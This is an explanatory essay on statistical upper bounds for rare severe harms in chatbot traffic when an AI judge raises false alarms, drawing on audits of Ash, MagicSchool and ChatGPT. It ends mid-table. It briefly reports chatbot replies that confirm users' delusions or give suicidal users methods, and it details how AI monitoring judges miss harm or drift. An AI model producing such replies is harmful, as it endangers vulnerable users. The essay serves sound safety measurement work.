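# Upper bounds on the rate of rare severe harms when an AI judge makes false alarms

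## Rare harms, imperfect judges and what an upper bound claims

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are severely harmful under a written definition. For a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, a severe harm might be a reply that confirms a user's paranoid delusion or gives a suicidal user a method. Such replies are rare, and developers look for them in samples of real traffic too large for people to read. They use a language model, called a judge, to label each output harmful or harmless. A "harmful" label is called a flag. Judges miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. When the harm is rare enough, false alarms far outnumber real cases, so the number of flags is a poor guide to the harm rate. A developer may still be able to state an upper bound, which the true rate exceeds only if a stated assumption fails or an outcome of small, stated probability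 has occurred.

A rare harm can still affect many people. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that even outputs a "safe" model hardly ever produces would appear at the scale of a deployed product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found severe "reality distortion potential", which includes an assistant confirming delusional beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations with Claude. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such conversations a day.

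### Why a model does the counting

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users across its products, according to CTV News. Reading a million conversations at one minute each would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, all that reading would find about 100 harmful ones. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads some of this material but cannot keep up with it.

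Privacy is the other reason. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran an automated pipeline over a representative sample of about 1.1 million conversations, and the HBS AI Institute notes that nobody on the research team saw what users had written. Sharma and colleagues worked the same way on 1.5 million Claude conversations. A small model screened out the irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the severity of the rest.

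So the evaluation has to use a judge that makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of outputs an imperfect judge marks generally differs from the true share, and that it is too high when the true share is low.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that the judge catches 80% of the harmful ones and correctly passes 99.9% of the 999,900 harmless ones. It then produces 80 true flags and about 1,000 false ones.

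| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

All the standard measures of a judge are ratios of cells in this table.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | harmful outputs ÷ all outputs | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Flag rate | flagged outputs ÷ all outputs | 0.108% |
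| Sensitivity | flagged harmful outputs ÷ all harmful outputs | 80% |
| Specificity | unflagged harmless outputs ÷ all harmless outputs | 99.9% |
| False-positive rate | one minus specificity | 0.1% |
| Precision | flagged harmful outputs ÷ all flagged outputs | 7.4% |
| Missed-harm rate | unflagged harmful outputs ÷ all unflagged outputs | 0.002%, or about 1 in 50,000 |

A developer who only runs the judge knows just the right-hand column of the first table. In the example, the flag rate is almost eleven times the harm rate, but the developer can't tell this from the flags alone. A correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimate estimates the harm rate from the flag rate, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are calculated from the inner cells.

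To fill in the inner cells, an expert has to decide whether each output is harmful, and that decision serves as the reference label. Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity because harmless conversations are common. A random sample is nearly useless for measuring sensitivity, since 3,000 conversations from the example would have less than a one-in-three chance of including a harmful one. Developers therefore need a known-harm set, a collection of outputs that people have already confirmed as harmful, and they have to hope that the judge does as well on harms nobody has collected.

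Precision is easy to confuse with specificity, but the two can differ widely when the target is rare. In the invented example, specificity is 99.9% and precision is 7.4%. For a real audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's labels, as reported in *Beyond Simulations*. (Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.) The target was suicidal thoughts or self-harm by the user rather than a harmful reply, but the arithmetic is the same. The clinicians found 6 cases. The judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594 conversations. Its false-positive rate of 0.84% was about eight times that of the example, yet its precision was 54.5%, because the target appeared in one conversation out of a hundred. OpenAI makes the same point about its own monitoring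 in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), noting that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A specificity of 99.9% is optimistic for an AI judge. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. Even the lowest of these is thirty times the 0.1% rate in the example, though ordinary traffic, such as coding questions and recipes, may well be easier to clear correctly than companion chat.

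### Estimates and one-sided bounds

Suppose experts review 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no harm. The natural estimate, or best guess, of the harm rate is then zero, but this doesn't show that harm never occurs. An upper bound is the highest rate at which this result would still be plausible.

The usual threshold for "implausible" is 5%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a random sample would contain as few harms as this one did, or fewer, exactly 5% of the time. At any higher rate, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes the method's performance over repeated samples. If a developer draws a fresh random sample every month and computes the bound this way, the bound will fall below the true rate in at most 5% of months over the long run. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this month's rate is below this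 month's bound, because calculating that probability would also require a judgment, made before sampling, of how likely the various rates were.

The bound is one-sided because a safety claim fails only if the true rate is above the bound. The more familiar two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so its upper end is higher. With no harms in n reviews, it is about 3.7/n, against 3/n for the one-sided bound. Published work mixes the two. Stamatis and colleagues use the one-sided rule for their failure rate and two-sided intervals for the judge. Their interval for a sensitivity of 6 out of 6 starts at 54%, whereas a one-sided lower limit would be 61%.

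Their audit also shows how far an upper bound can exceed an estimate. In 20,000 conversations they found 3 in which a user showed signs of self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources. That is an estimated failure rate of 0.015%, or up to 0.028% once they allow for cases the judge may have missed. The random sample of 600 contained no such failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.50%, more than thirty times the lower estimate. But the estimate depends on the judge having missed few cases, and the evidence for that is a sensitivity measured on six conversations. The bound is a weaker claim but a safer one, because it requires only a random sample and clinicians who recognise a failure when they read one.

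### The zero-event bound

When a sample contains no harms, the bound has a simple form. Let r be the harm rate. A randomly chosen conversation is harmless with probability 1 − r, so n independently chosen conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − r)^n. The bound is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, so r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the zero-event case in 1983 and applies it to safety benchmarks, where ruling out a 1% harm rate with a 5% risk of error takes 299 clean trials.

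| Reviews, no harm found | Exact bound | 3/n | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

Each tenfold reduction in the ceiling requires ten times as many reviews. The last column shows a less obvious difficulty. In the running example the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and a developer who wants to claim that rate as a ceiling must review 30,000 conversations and find no harms. A sample of that size contains three harmful conversations on average, so the attempt fails nineteen times out of twenty. One harm in the sample raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Three harms raise it to about 7.8/n, which for 30,000 reviews is roughly 1 in 3,900. To have a 90% chance of finding no harms, the developer would need a true rate near 1 in 285,000. In practice,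 developers can use the zero-event bound to certify only systems whose true rate is well below the ceiling.

It also assumes that the sample is random, the draws are independent and the reviewers are right. Replacing the expert with the judge violates the third assumption. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that estimates how many records in a database meet a written criterion. The system's nominal 90% intervals covered the true count in 92% of the estimates tested, but "true count" there means the number of records that the production system, with a language model as its final judge, would accept. Agreement with independent labels is explicitly outside the paper's scope. A developer who applied the same method to harm could get a valid interval, but it would bound the number of cases the judge flags rather than the number of harmful cases.

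### What to count, and what "severe" means

A harm rate needs a denominator. Suppose 200,000 people wrote the million conversations, and each conversation contains ten replies. If each of the 100 harmful conversations contains one harmful reply and comes from a different person, the harm rate is 1 in 100,000 replies, 1 in 10,000 conversations or 1 in 2,000 users. Similarly, OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week.

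The unit also affects how much information a sample provides. If 3,000 replies come from 300 conversations, treating them as independent trials makes the ceiling too low, because a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Changing the denominator can also raise the bound sharply. Ash's zero failures in 600 conversations support a ceiling of 0.50% of all conversations. But only 6 of those conversations involved a user at risk, and zero failures in 6 is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% among the people the safeguard is meant to protect.

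The definition of a severe harm affects the measured rate as much as the unit does. Kaur observes that the scoring rule defines the event and therefore the rate, so the same model has a higher harm rate under a stricter judge that also flags borderline outputs. Sharma and colleagues defined four levels, from "none" to "severe", for each kind of harm. An assistant that validates questionable beliefs is "moderate" on their scale, and one that confirms delusional beliefs is "severe". They checked their judge against human ratings and found over 95% of its ratings within one level of the human's, but this measure accepts a "moderate" rating where the human chose "severe", and the reverse. OpenAI's figures on suicide differ in both definition and unit, so neither can be converted into the other. They show that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning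 or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

Expert reviewers do not remove the ambiguity either. The clinicians who scored ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. When harms are rare, a single disputed case can change the result. If a sample of 30,000 conversations contains one borderline case and no clear harms, the decision on that case determines whether the upper bound is 1 in 10,000 or about 1 in 6,300. Unless the developer fixes the unit and the definition of harm before the review starts, that decision falls to someone who already knows which answer makes the result look better.

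With both fixed, two questions remain for the example of a million conversations. How low an upper bound can the developer defend when about 1,000 of the 1,080 flags are false and nobody knows the judge's specificity exactly? And how many flagged and unflagged conversations must experts read to support that bound?

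## How a small false-positive rate swamps a rare harm

A short equation links the flag rate to the harm rate r, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. A share r of outputs is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction s of them. The remaining 1 − r is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction f of that. The flag rate p is the sum:

p = s × r + f × (1 − r)

In the example of a million conversations, the judge flags 0.108% of them. Harmful conversations that it flags make up 0.8 × 0.0001, or 0.008%, of the total, and harmless ones that it flags make up 0.001 × 0.9999, or about 0.1%.

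The developer knows p and wants r. Collecting the terms in r gives p − f = r × (s − f), so

r = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Lee and colleagues apply the same equation to language-model judges, as do Chen, Lu and colleagues in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). With the example's numbers, the correction gives (0.00108 − 0.001) ÷ (0.8 − 0.001), which is almost exactly the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

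The uncorrected flag rate equals the harm rate at only one point, where there are as many false flags as missed harms. For this judge, that point is a harm rate of about 0.5%, using the condition that Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) give in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*. At lower harm rates, the flag rate overstates the harm rate, and 1 in 10,000 is one-fiftieth of 0.5%.

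### The same 1,080 flags under different assumptions

The correction subtracts the false-positive rate, 0.100%, from the flag rate, 0.108%. Because these rates are so close, a slight error in the false-positive rate can erase the difference or multiply it. The table applies the formula to the same 1,080 flags, with sensitivity fixed at 80%.

| Assumed specificity | False flags that implies | Flags left over as true | Corrected rate per 10,000 |
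|---|---|---|---|
| 99.80% | 2,000 | −920 | −11.5, reported as 0 |
| 99.89% | 1,100 | −20 | −0.3, reported as 0 |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 99.91% | 900 | 180 | 2.3 |
| 99.95% | 500 | 580 | 7.3 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 980 | 12.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,080 | 13.5 |

Each change of 0.01 percentage points in specificity adds or removes 100 false flags. At 80% sensitivity, 125 harmful conversations produce 100 true flags, so each change shifts the estimate by 1.25 per 10,000, which is more than the entire harm rate.

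A harm rate can't be negative, so in practice a negative result is set to zero. Lee and colleagues similarly cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1. A developer who assumed a specificity of 99.89%, an error of 0.01 percentage points, would then report a harm rate of zero even though the sample contained 100 harmful conversations.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, treat a negative estimate as a warning that no harm rate could have produced the observed flag rate with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. They recommend leaving out such combinations of sensitivity and specificity when trying a range of assumptions. That is sensible for a specificity of 99.80%, which implies about 2,000 flags when the judge produced 1,080. It is too strict for 99.89%. A judge with that specificity would flag about 1,100 of a million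 harmless conversations, give or take 33, so a count of 1,080 would be unremarkable. The flags rule out only specificities well below 99.89%.

Sensitivity matters far less than specificity here. With specificity held at 99.9%, raising the assumed sensitivity from 60% to 100% lowers the corrected rate only from 1.3 to 0.8 per 10,000. A small error in the false-positive rate f shifts the corrected rate r by (1 − r) ÷ (s − f) times the error, while the same error in the sensitivity s shifts it by r ÷ (s − f) times. The first shift is (1 − r) ÷ r times the second, so when r is 1 in 10,000, an error in specificity shifts the corrected rate 9,999 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about rare violations on Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

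Guessing the sensitivity is still risky. The two errors are unlikely to be equal, because a judge can miss a whole kind of harm that nobody thought to test for. If the true sensitivity were 10%, the same 80 true flags would imply about 8 harmful conversations per 10,000.

The correction can depend on very few observations, as a medical survey shows. Edwards and colleagues re-analysed rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. They took specificity from a separate study in which 31 of 32 people without HIV tested negative. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the one false positive had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%. With one more false positive, it would have been below zero. HIV was hundreds of times more common in that survey than harm is in the example, so errors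 in specificity that were tolerable there would make the correction useless at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Knowing the specificity exactly

Even if the developer knew that the specificity was exactly 99.9%, the number of false flags per million conversations would vary around 1,000. If each harmless conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the standard deviation is about 32, roughly the square root of 1,000. The developer is looking for 80 true flags against that variation. An ordinary month with 32 extra false flags would look like a month with 40 extra harmful conversations.

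Rogan and Gladen's variance formula, which Edwards and colleagues restate, turns this into a standard error for the corrected rate:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) ÷ (s − f)

For a million conversations, the standard error is 0.41 per 10,000, on an estimate of 1.0 per 10,000. A judge with the same sensitivity and no false positives would have a standard error of 0.11 per 10,000. False positives therefore make the estimate almost four times less precise, even when the developer subtracts the right number of them on average.

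The corrected rate is less reliable in smaller samples. In 100,000 conversations, the judge produces about 8 true flags and 100 false ones, and the number of false flags has a standard deviation of 10. The corrected rate would therefore be negative about one time in five, even if every assumption were correct.

More traffic does reduce the standard error. A hundred million conversations would bring it down to 0.04 per 10,000, and Lee and colleagues point out that a judge can label very large samples cheaply. But more traffic doesn't correct an error in the assumed specificity. An error of 0.01 percentage points would still move the estimate by 1.25 per 10,000, and the developer would have a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

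### How selective a judge would have to be

The arithmetic also limits precision, the share of flags that are right. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate: how many times as often the judge flags a harmful output as a harmless one. Dividing the true flags, s × r, by the false ones, f × (1 − r), gives

true flags ÷ false flags = likelihood ratio × r ÷ (1 − r)

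For at least half the flags to be right, the left side must be at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − r) ÷ r. When r is 1 in 10,000, the ratio must be at least 9,999. The judge in the example has a ratio of 800, and its precision is 7.4%. To reach 50% precision with the same sensitivity, it could flag at most one in about 12,500 harmless conversations, a specificity of 99.992%. Reaching 90% would require a ratio of about 90,000 and at most one false flag in roughly 112,000 harmless conversations.

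In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) proves the general version of this limit for tools that predict violent re-arrest before trial. At a base rate of 3%, such a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of the people it flags to be true positives, and Pollanen puts current tools at 2 to 6. Axelsson (1999) made a similar point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that looks for rare break-ins.

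In published tests, most AI judges fall far short of a ratio of 9,999. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares a language-model grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about whether a response was harmful in a given category. Humans marked 146 as harmful. The grader caught 70 of these and added 233 false positives. It was right about 94% of the time, but a grader that never flagged anything would have been right 97% of the time. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that look for made-up citations, and calculates that if 2% of citations were fabricated, 24 out of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be wrong.

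The table carries these results, and the Ash audit, over to a target that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

| Judge | Likelihood ratio | Precision as published | Share of real cases behind that figure | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash audit, user at risk of self-harm | about 119 | 54.5% | 1% | 1.2% |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, harmful response | about 10 | 23.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
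| *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1, fabricated citation | about 2 | 4.0% | 2% | 0.02% |

The last column assumes that each judge's error rates would stay the same, though ordinary traffic may be easier to judge. The rates would have to change by a large factor to bring any of these judges near 50%. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how rare the target is, which is why *HALLMARK* can say that a benchmark's ranking of tools carries over to real use even though its precision figures do not.

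Adjusting the judge's scores to make them accurate probabilities doesn't remove the limit. Pollanen shows that any rescaling that keeps outputs in the same order leaves the same outputs above the corresponding threshold, so the likelihood ratio is unchanged. Raising the threshold can improve the ratio, but the judge will usually miss more harm. Otherwise, the judge has to become better at distinguishing harmful outputs from harmless ones.

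*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, greatly improved the precision of its AI judges. The team ran 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, on 2,482 artificial test cases. Of the 4,002 flags, 24 were right, a precision of 0.6%. The team then chose a judge model for each failure, rewrote many of the instructions to require clear and serious violations, and for most failures counted a flag only if all repeated runs (up to five) agreed. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were right.

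The 21 judges together raised 45 false flags in about 52,000 judgments, a false-positive rate of 0.086%. So the example's 0.1% is attainable, at least on cases that the team also used to tune the judges. If the harm occurred in 1 in 10,000 cases, only about 10% of the flags from a judge with that rate would be correct, even if it caught every real case.

Some of the gain may also have come from narrowing what counts as a failure, since several of the new instructions tell the judge to pass any case that is a matter of opinion. This is reasonable for MagicSchool, which wanted a list of problems short enough for its analysts to read. A developer estimating a harm rate would first have to check that the written definition of harm excludes the same cases. The new judges caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set, but the team had written those failures to be unmistakable, so the result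 is only weak evidence of how well the judges detect subtler harm.

### Why a real improvement barely shows

False flags also distort the trend in harm, because they don't cancel out when a developer takes the ratio of two flag counts. Suppose a safety fix halves the number of harmful conversations from 100 to 50. True flags fall from 80 to 40, but false flags stay at about 1,000. Total flags therefore fall from about 1,080 to 1,040, a drop of only 3.7%, even though harmful conversations fell by 50%.

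Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula for this dilution in medical database studies. If R is the true ratio of the new rate to the old one, r the old rate and LR the likelihood ratio, then

observed ratio = R + (1 − R) ÷ (1 + r × (LR − 1))

If the harm rate halves (R = 0.5) from r = 0.0001 and the judge's likelihood ratio (LR) is 800, the observed ratio of flag rates is 0.963, a drop of only 3.7%. The relative change in flags is roughly the relative change in harm multiplied by the judge's precision, here 7.4%. A doubling of harm would likewise raise flags by only 7.4%.

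Goldstein and colleagues note that a ratio between two groups is nearly unbiased when specificity is nearly perfect, whatever the sensitivity. The rarer the target, the closer to perfect the specificity has to be. A specificity of 99.9% would work very well for a condition that affects one patient in ten, but it would hide most of the difference between the groups for a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000.

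Halving the harm would reduce the expected number of monthly flags by 40, but the difference between two monthly counts of about 1,000 flags has a standard deviation of 46. The number of flags would therefore still rise in nearly one comparison out of five. Much larger samples would make the fall detectable, but only if the judge's false-positive rate stayed constant. A drop in that rate from 0.100% to 0.096% would also remove 40 flags per million conversations, with no change in harm. A rise to 0.110% would add 100 flags, the same number that 125 new harmful conversations would add.

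Judges sometimes change without their users choosing it. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in one day, and Rohlfs and colleagues report that it took real investigation to confirm that the product had not become worse. A drop that large prompts someone to look, but a fall of a few thousandths of a percentage point in the false-positive rate would look like ordinary monthly variation. If the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, that fall could make the harm appear to have halved.

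## Which upper bounds survive when specificity is uncertain

A developer can state a valid upper bound without knowing the judge's specificity. The corrected harm rate rises with the assumed specificity, so it is highest at 100%. In the example, if the judge catches 80% of harmful conversations, 1,080 flags give a maximum rate of 13.5 per 10,000. Assuming perfect specificity almost certainly overstates the harm rate, but an overestimate is still a valid upper bound.

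### The perfect-specificity ceiling

In the equation p = s × r + f × (1 − r), the second term counts false flags and can't be negative. The sensitivity s times the harm rate r therefore can't exceed the flag rate p:

r ≤ p ÷ s

In the example, the ceiling is 0.108% ÷ 0.8 = 0.135%, or about 1 in 740. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives this ceiling for language-model classifiers and proves that a yes-or-no judge's flag rate and sensitivity alone can't support a lower one. If the traffic contained 1,350 harmful conversations, a judge with 80% sensitivity and no false alarms would catch 1,080 and miss 270, so the developer would see the same 1,080 flags. Only evidence that some of the flags are false can rule out this case.

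*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) shows that when the flag rate lies between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, the corrected rate falls as either one rises. A cautious upper limit should therefore use low values for both, which means the developer assumes that the judge makes few false alarms and misses a lot of harm. If the sensitivity could be as low as 60%, the upper limit would rise from 13.5 to 18 per 10,000.

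Assuming perfect specificity can be a mistake when estimating a rate. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) notes that many COVID-19 antibody surveys reporting low rates made no adjustment for test errors, and that others may have assumed perfect specificity. Surveys that assume this count false positives as infections. If a developer makes the same assumption about an AI judge, the resulting upper bound on the rate of harm is still valid, but loose.

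### Proving that the judge makes false alarms

To lower the upper bound on the harm rate, the developer has to show that the judge makes at least a certain number of false alarms. Validation is usually meant to show that false alarms are few, so it usually produces an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which doesn't help lower the bound.

Suppose experts review 10,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations, 10 of which the judge has flagged. The estimated false-positive rate is 10 per 10,000, which gives a corrected rate of 1.0 per 10,000. But the actual false-positive rate could be lower. Its one-sided 95% lower limit is about 5.4 per 10,000, the rate at which a sample of this size would contain 10 or more false flags only 5% of the time. Subtracting 5.4 from the flag rate of 10.8 per 10,000 and dividing by the sensitivity gives a ceiling of about 6.7 per 10,000. That is half the perfect-specificity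 ceiling but still almost seven times the true rate.

Each additional false alarm per 10,000 that the developer can prove lowers the upper bound on the harm rate by 1.25 per 10,000. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, found nearly the same slope in an antibody survey, where reducing the false-positive rate by one percentage point raised the implied prevalence by about 1.3 points.

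The lower limit depends heavily on how many false flags the experts see:

| Harmless conversations reviewed | False flags found | Lower limit on false-positive rate, per 10,000 | Ceiling on harm rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 8.4 | 3.0 |

If the experts find no false flags, the lower limit on the false-alarm rate is zero, so the upper bound stays at 13.5 however many conversations they read. More traffic can't replace these reviews either. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* notes that a survey's interval doesn't shrink to zero width as the survey grows.

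The reviewed conversations must also resemble ordinary traffic. Developers often test judges on difficult borderline cases, which is sensible for finding weaknesses but can produce false assurance here. If a harder test set drew 15 false flags in 10,000 instead of 10, the lower limit on the false-flag rate would rise to 9.2 per 10,000 and the ceiling on the harm rate would fall to 1.9, although the traffic had not changed. The developer would have no warning of this error, whereas with 20 false flags the lower limit would be 13.3, which is impossible because it exceeds the whole flag rate.

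### Checking the flags themselves

The developer can avoid the specificity problem by having experts read the flags. Every harmful conversation is either flagged or unflagged. The flagged ones make up a share of all traffic equal to the flag rate times the precision, and the unflagged ones a share equal to the unflagged share times the missed-harm rate. So

harm rate = flag rate × precision + unflagged share × missed-harm rate

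In the example, the first product is 0.108% × 7.4%, or 0.8 per 10,000, and the second is 99.892% × 0.002%, or 0.2 per 10,000. They add up to the true rate of 1.0 per 10,000. The calculation doesn't use specificity, because the experts count the false flags directly. The judge flags only 1,080 of a million conversations, so the experts could read them all.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) uses this division for document searches in lawsuits. Reviewers sample the documents that a search retrieved and the ones it didn't, estimate the number of relevant documents in each group, and add the two estimates. In the chatbot case, the flagged group is small and takes little work to check. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the other 998,920 conversations, and the developer has two ways to limit it.

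One way to get an upper bound is to sample the unflagged conversations. If experts read 30,000 of them at random and find no harm, the zero-event bound puts the missed-harm rate at no more than 1.0 per 10,000. Adding the 0.8 from the checked flags gives an upper bound of 1.8 per 10,000 on the total rate. Because the judge has already flagged some of the harmful conversations, a sample of the unflagged ones is much more likely to contain no harm than a sample of all traffic. If one in 50,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, a sample of 30,000 has a 55% chance of containing none, compared with 5% for a sample of the same size from all traffic.

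The other is to divide the checked flags by a lower limit on sensitivity:

harm rate = flag rate × precision ÷ sensitivity

With 80 true flags and a sensitivity of exactly 80%, this gives 1.0 per 10,000. The developer needs a set of known harms that represents the harms in real traffic, but doesn't need to read unflagged conversations. If the judge misses a kind of harm that the set leaves out, the calculated rate will be too low. A random sample of unflagged conversations doesn't depend on anyone anticipating the right kinds of harm.

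The audit of Ash gives a failure rate of 0.028% after allowing for missed cases. This is the estimated rate of 0.015% divided by 54%, the lower end of the interval for the judge's sensitivity. It doesn't account for sampling error in the estimated rate, which rests on only three failures, and another 20,000 conversations might well contain six. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for the count and 2.5% for the sensitivity gives an upper bound of about 0.081%, nearly three times as high.

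### Assumptions about missed harm

If developers replaced the unflagged sample with a cautious-sounding guess, such as a missed-harm rate of at most 1 in 1,000, that guess alone would keep the upper bound at about 10 per 10,000 or higher, whatever the judge or the experts found among the flags.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, criticizes an earlier analysis of COVID-19 testing by Manski and Molinari, which assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. If as many as 40% of the people who test negative may be infected, the upper bound on prevalence can't fall below 40%, however few tests are positive. Stoye instead assumes that sensitivity is between 70% and 95%. When 10% of tests are positive, the first assumption allows up to 46% of tested people to be infected, while the second, with no false positives,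 allows about 14%. With a limit on sensitivity, the upper bound falls as the judge flags fewer cases, so this is the better assumption for a developer who can't measure the missed-harm rate. Measuring that rate also avoids the problem, because its upper bound falls as more unflagged cases are checked and found harmless.

A sample that is too small can also make a search look complete when it isn't. In Webber's example, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, and reviewers sample 100 retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 that were not retrieved. About one time in twenty, the second sample contains nothing relevant, and the estimate is that the search found everything. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches this way have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a missed document. An upper bound removes this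 incentive because it falls as the sample grows. If reviewers find no harm in 100 unflagged conversations, the missed-harm rate could be up to 3%, but if they find none in 30,000, it could be only up to 0.01%.

### Why zero flags bound nothing

If the judge had flagged none of the million conversations, the ceiling p ÷ s would be close to zero for any reasonable sensitivity. But a judge that never flags anything would produce the same result, so the developer would still need evidence that the sensitivity is reasonable.

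*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a company that ran an automated check on conversations with its AI agent, which takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model behind the check had often described problems in its notes, but the final pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The check's sensitivity to these defects was effectively zero, so its zero failures were compatible with any defect rate.

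Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's flags carry no information about the harm rate unless the developer has evidence that the judge flags harmful and harmless conversations at different rates. For example, a judge that flags 0.108% of each would produce about 1,080 flags per million conversations whether the harm rate was zero, 1 in 10,000 or 100%. Assuming that the judge flags harmful conversations at least as often as harmless ones isn't enough, because the two rates could still be equal. They also show that a method that always reports an interval, and is valid at the 95% level without evidence that the rates differ, would have to report "between 0% and 100%" in at least 90% of samples.

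Adding more judges doesn't help by itself, because language models share training data and can make the same mistakes. In a set of 1,000 responses that Chen and colleagues re-analysed, experts had marked 65% as toxic. GPT-4 missed 20.5% of the toxic responses, GPT-4 Turbo 33.8% and Claude-2 65.5%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed about 4.5% of the toxic responses, but all three missed 14.2%. A developer who multiplied the three miss rates together would therefore have understated the missed harm by a factor of about three. These are old models, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

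### Splitting the 5%

Most of the calculations so far have treated only one quantity as uncertain, but in practice the developer estimates several from samples. If the developer calculates a separate 95% limit for each estimate and puts all the limits into the formula, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the limits, so with three limits, each can have a 1.67% chance of failing. The chance that any of them fails is then at most the sum, 5%, even if the errors are related. Suppose the million conversations are a random sample of ongoing traffic, and the judge catches 80 of the 100 outputs in a representative set of known harmful outputs.

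| Quantity | Observed | Limit with 1.67% error |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1,080 in 1,000,000 | at most 11.52 per 10,000 |
| False-positive rate | 10 in 10,000 | at least 4.48 per 10,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80 in 100 | at least 70.0% |

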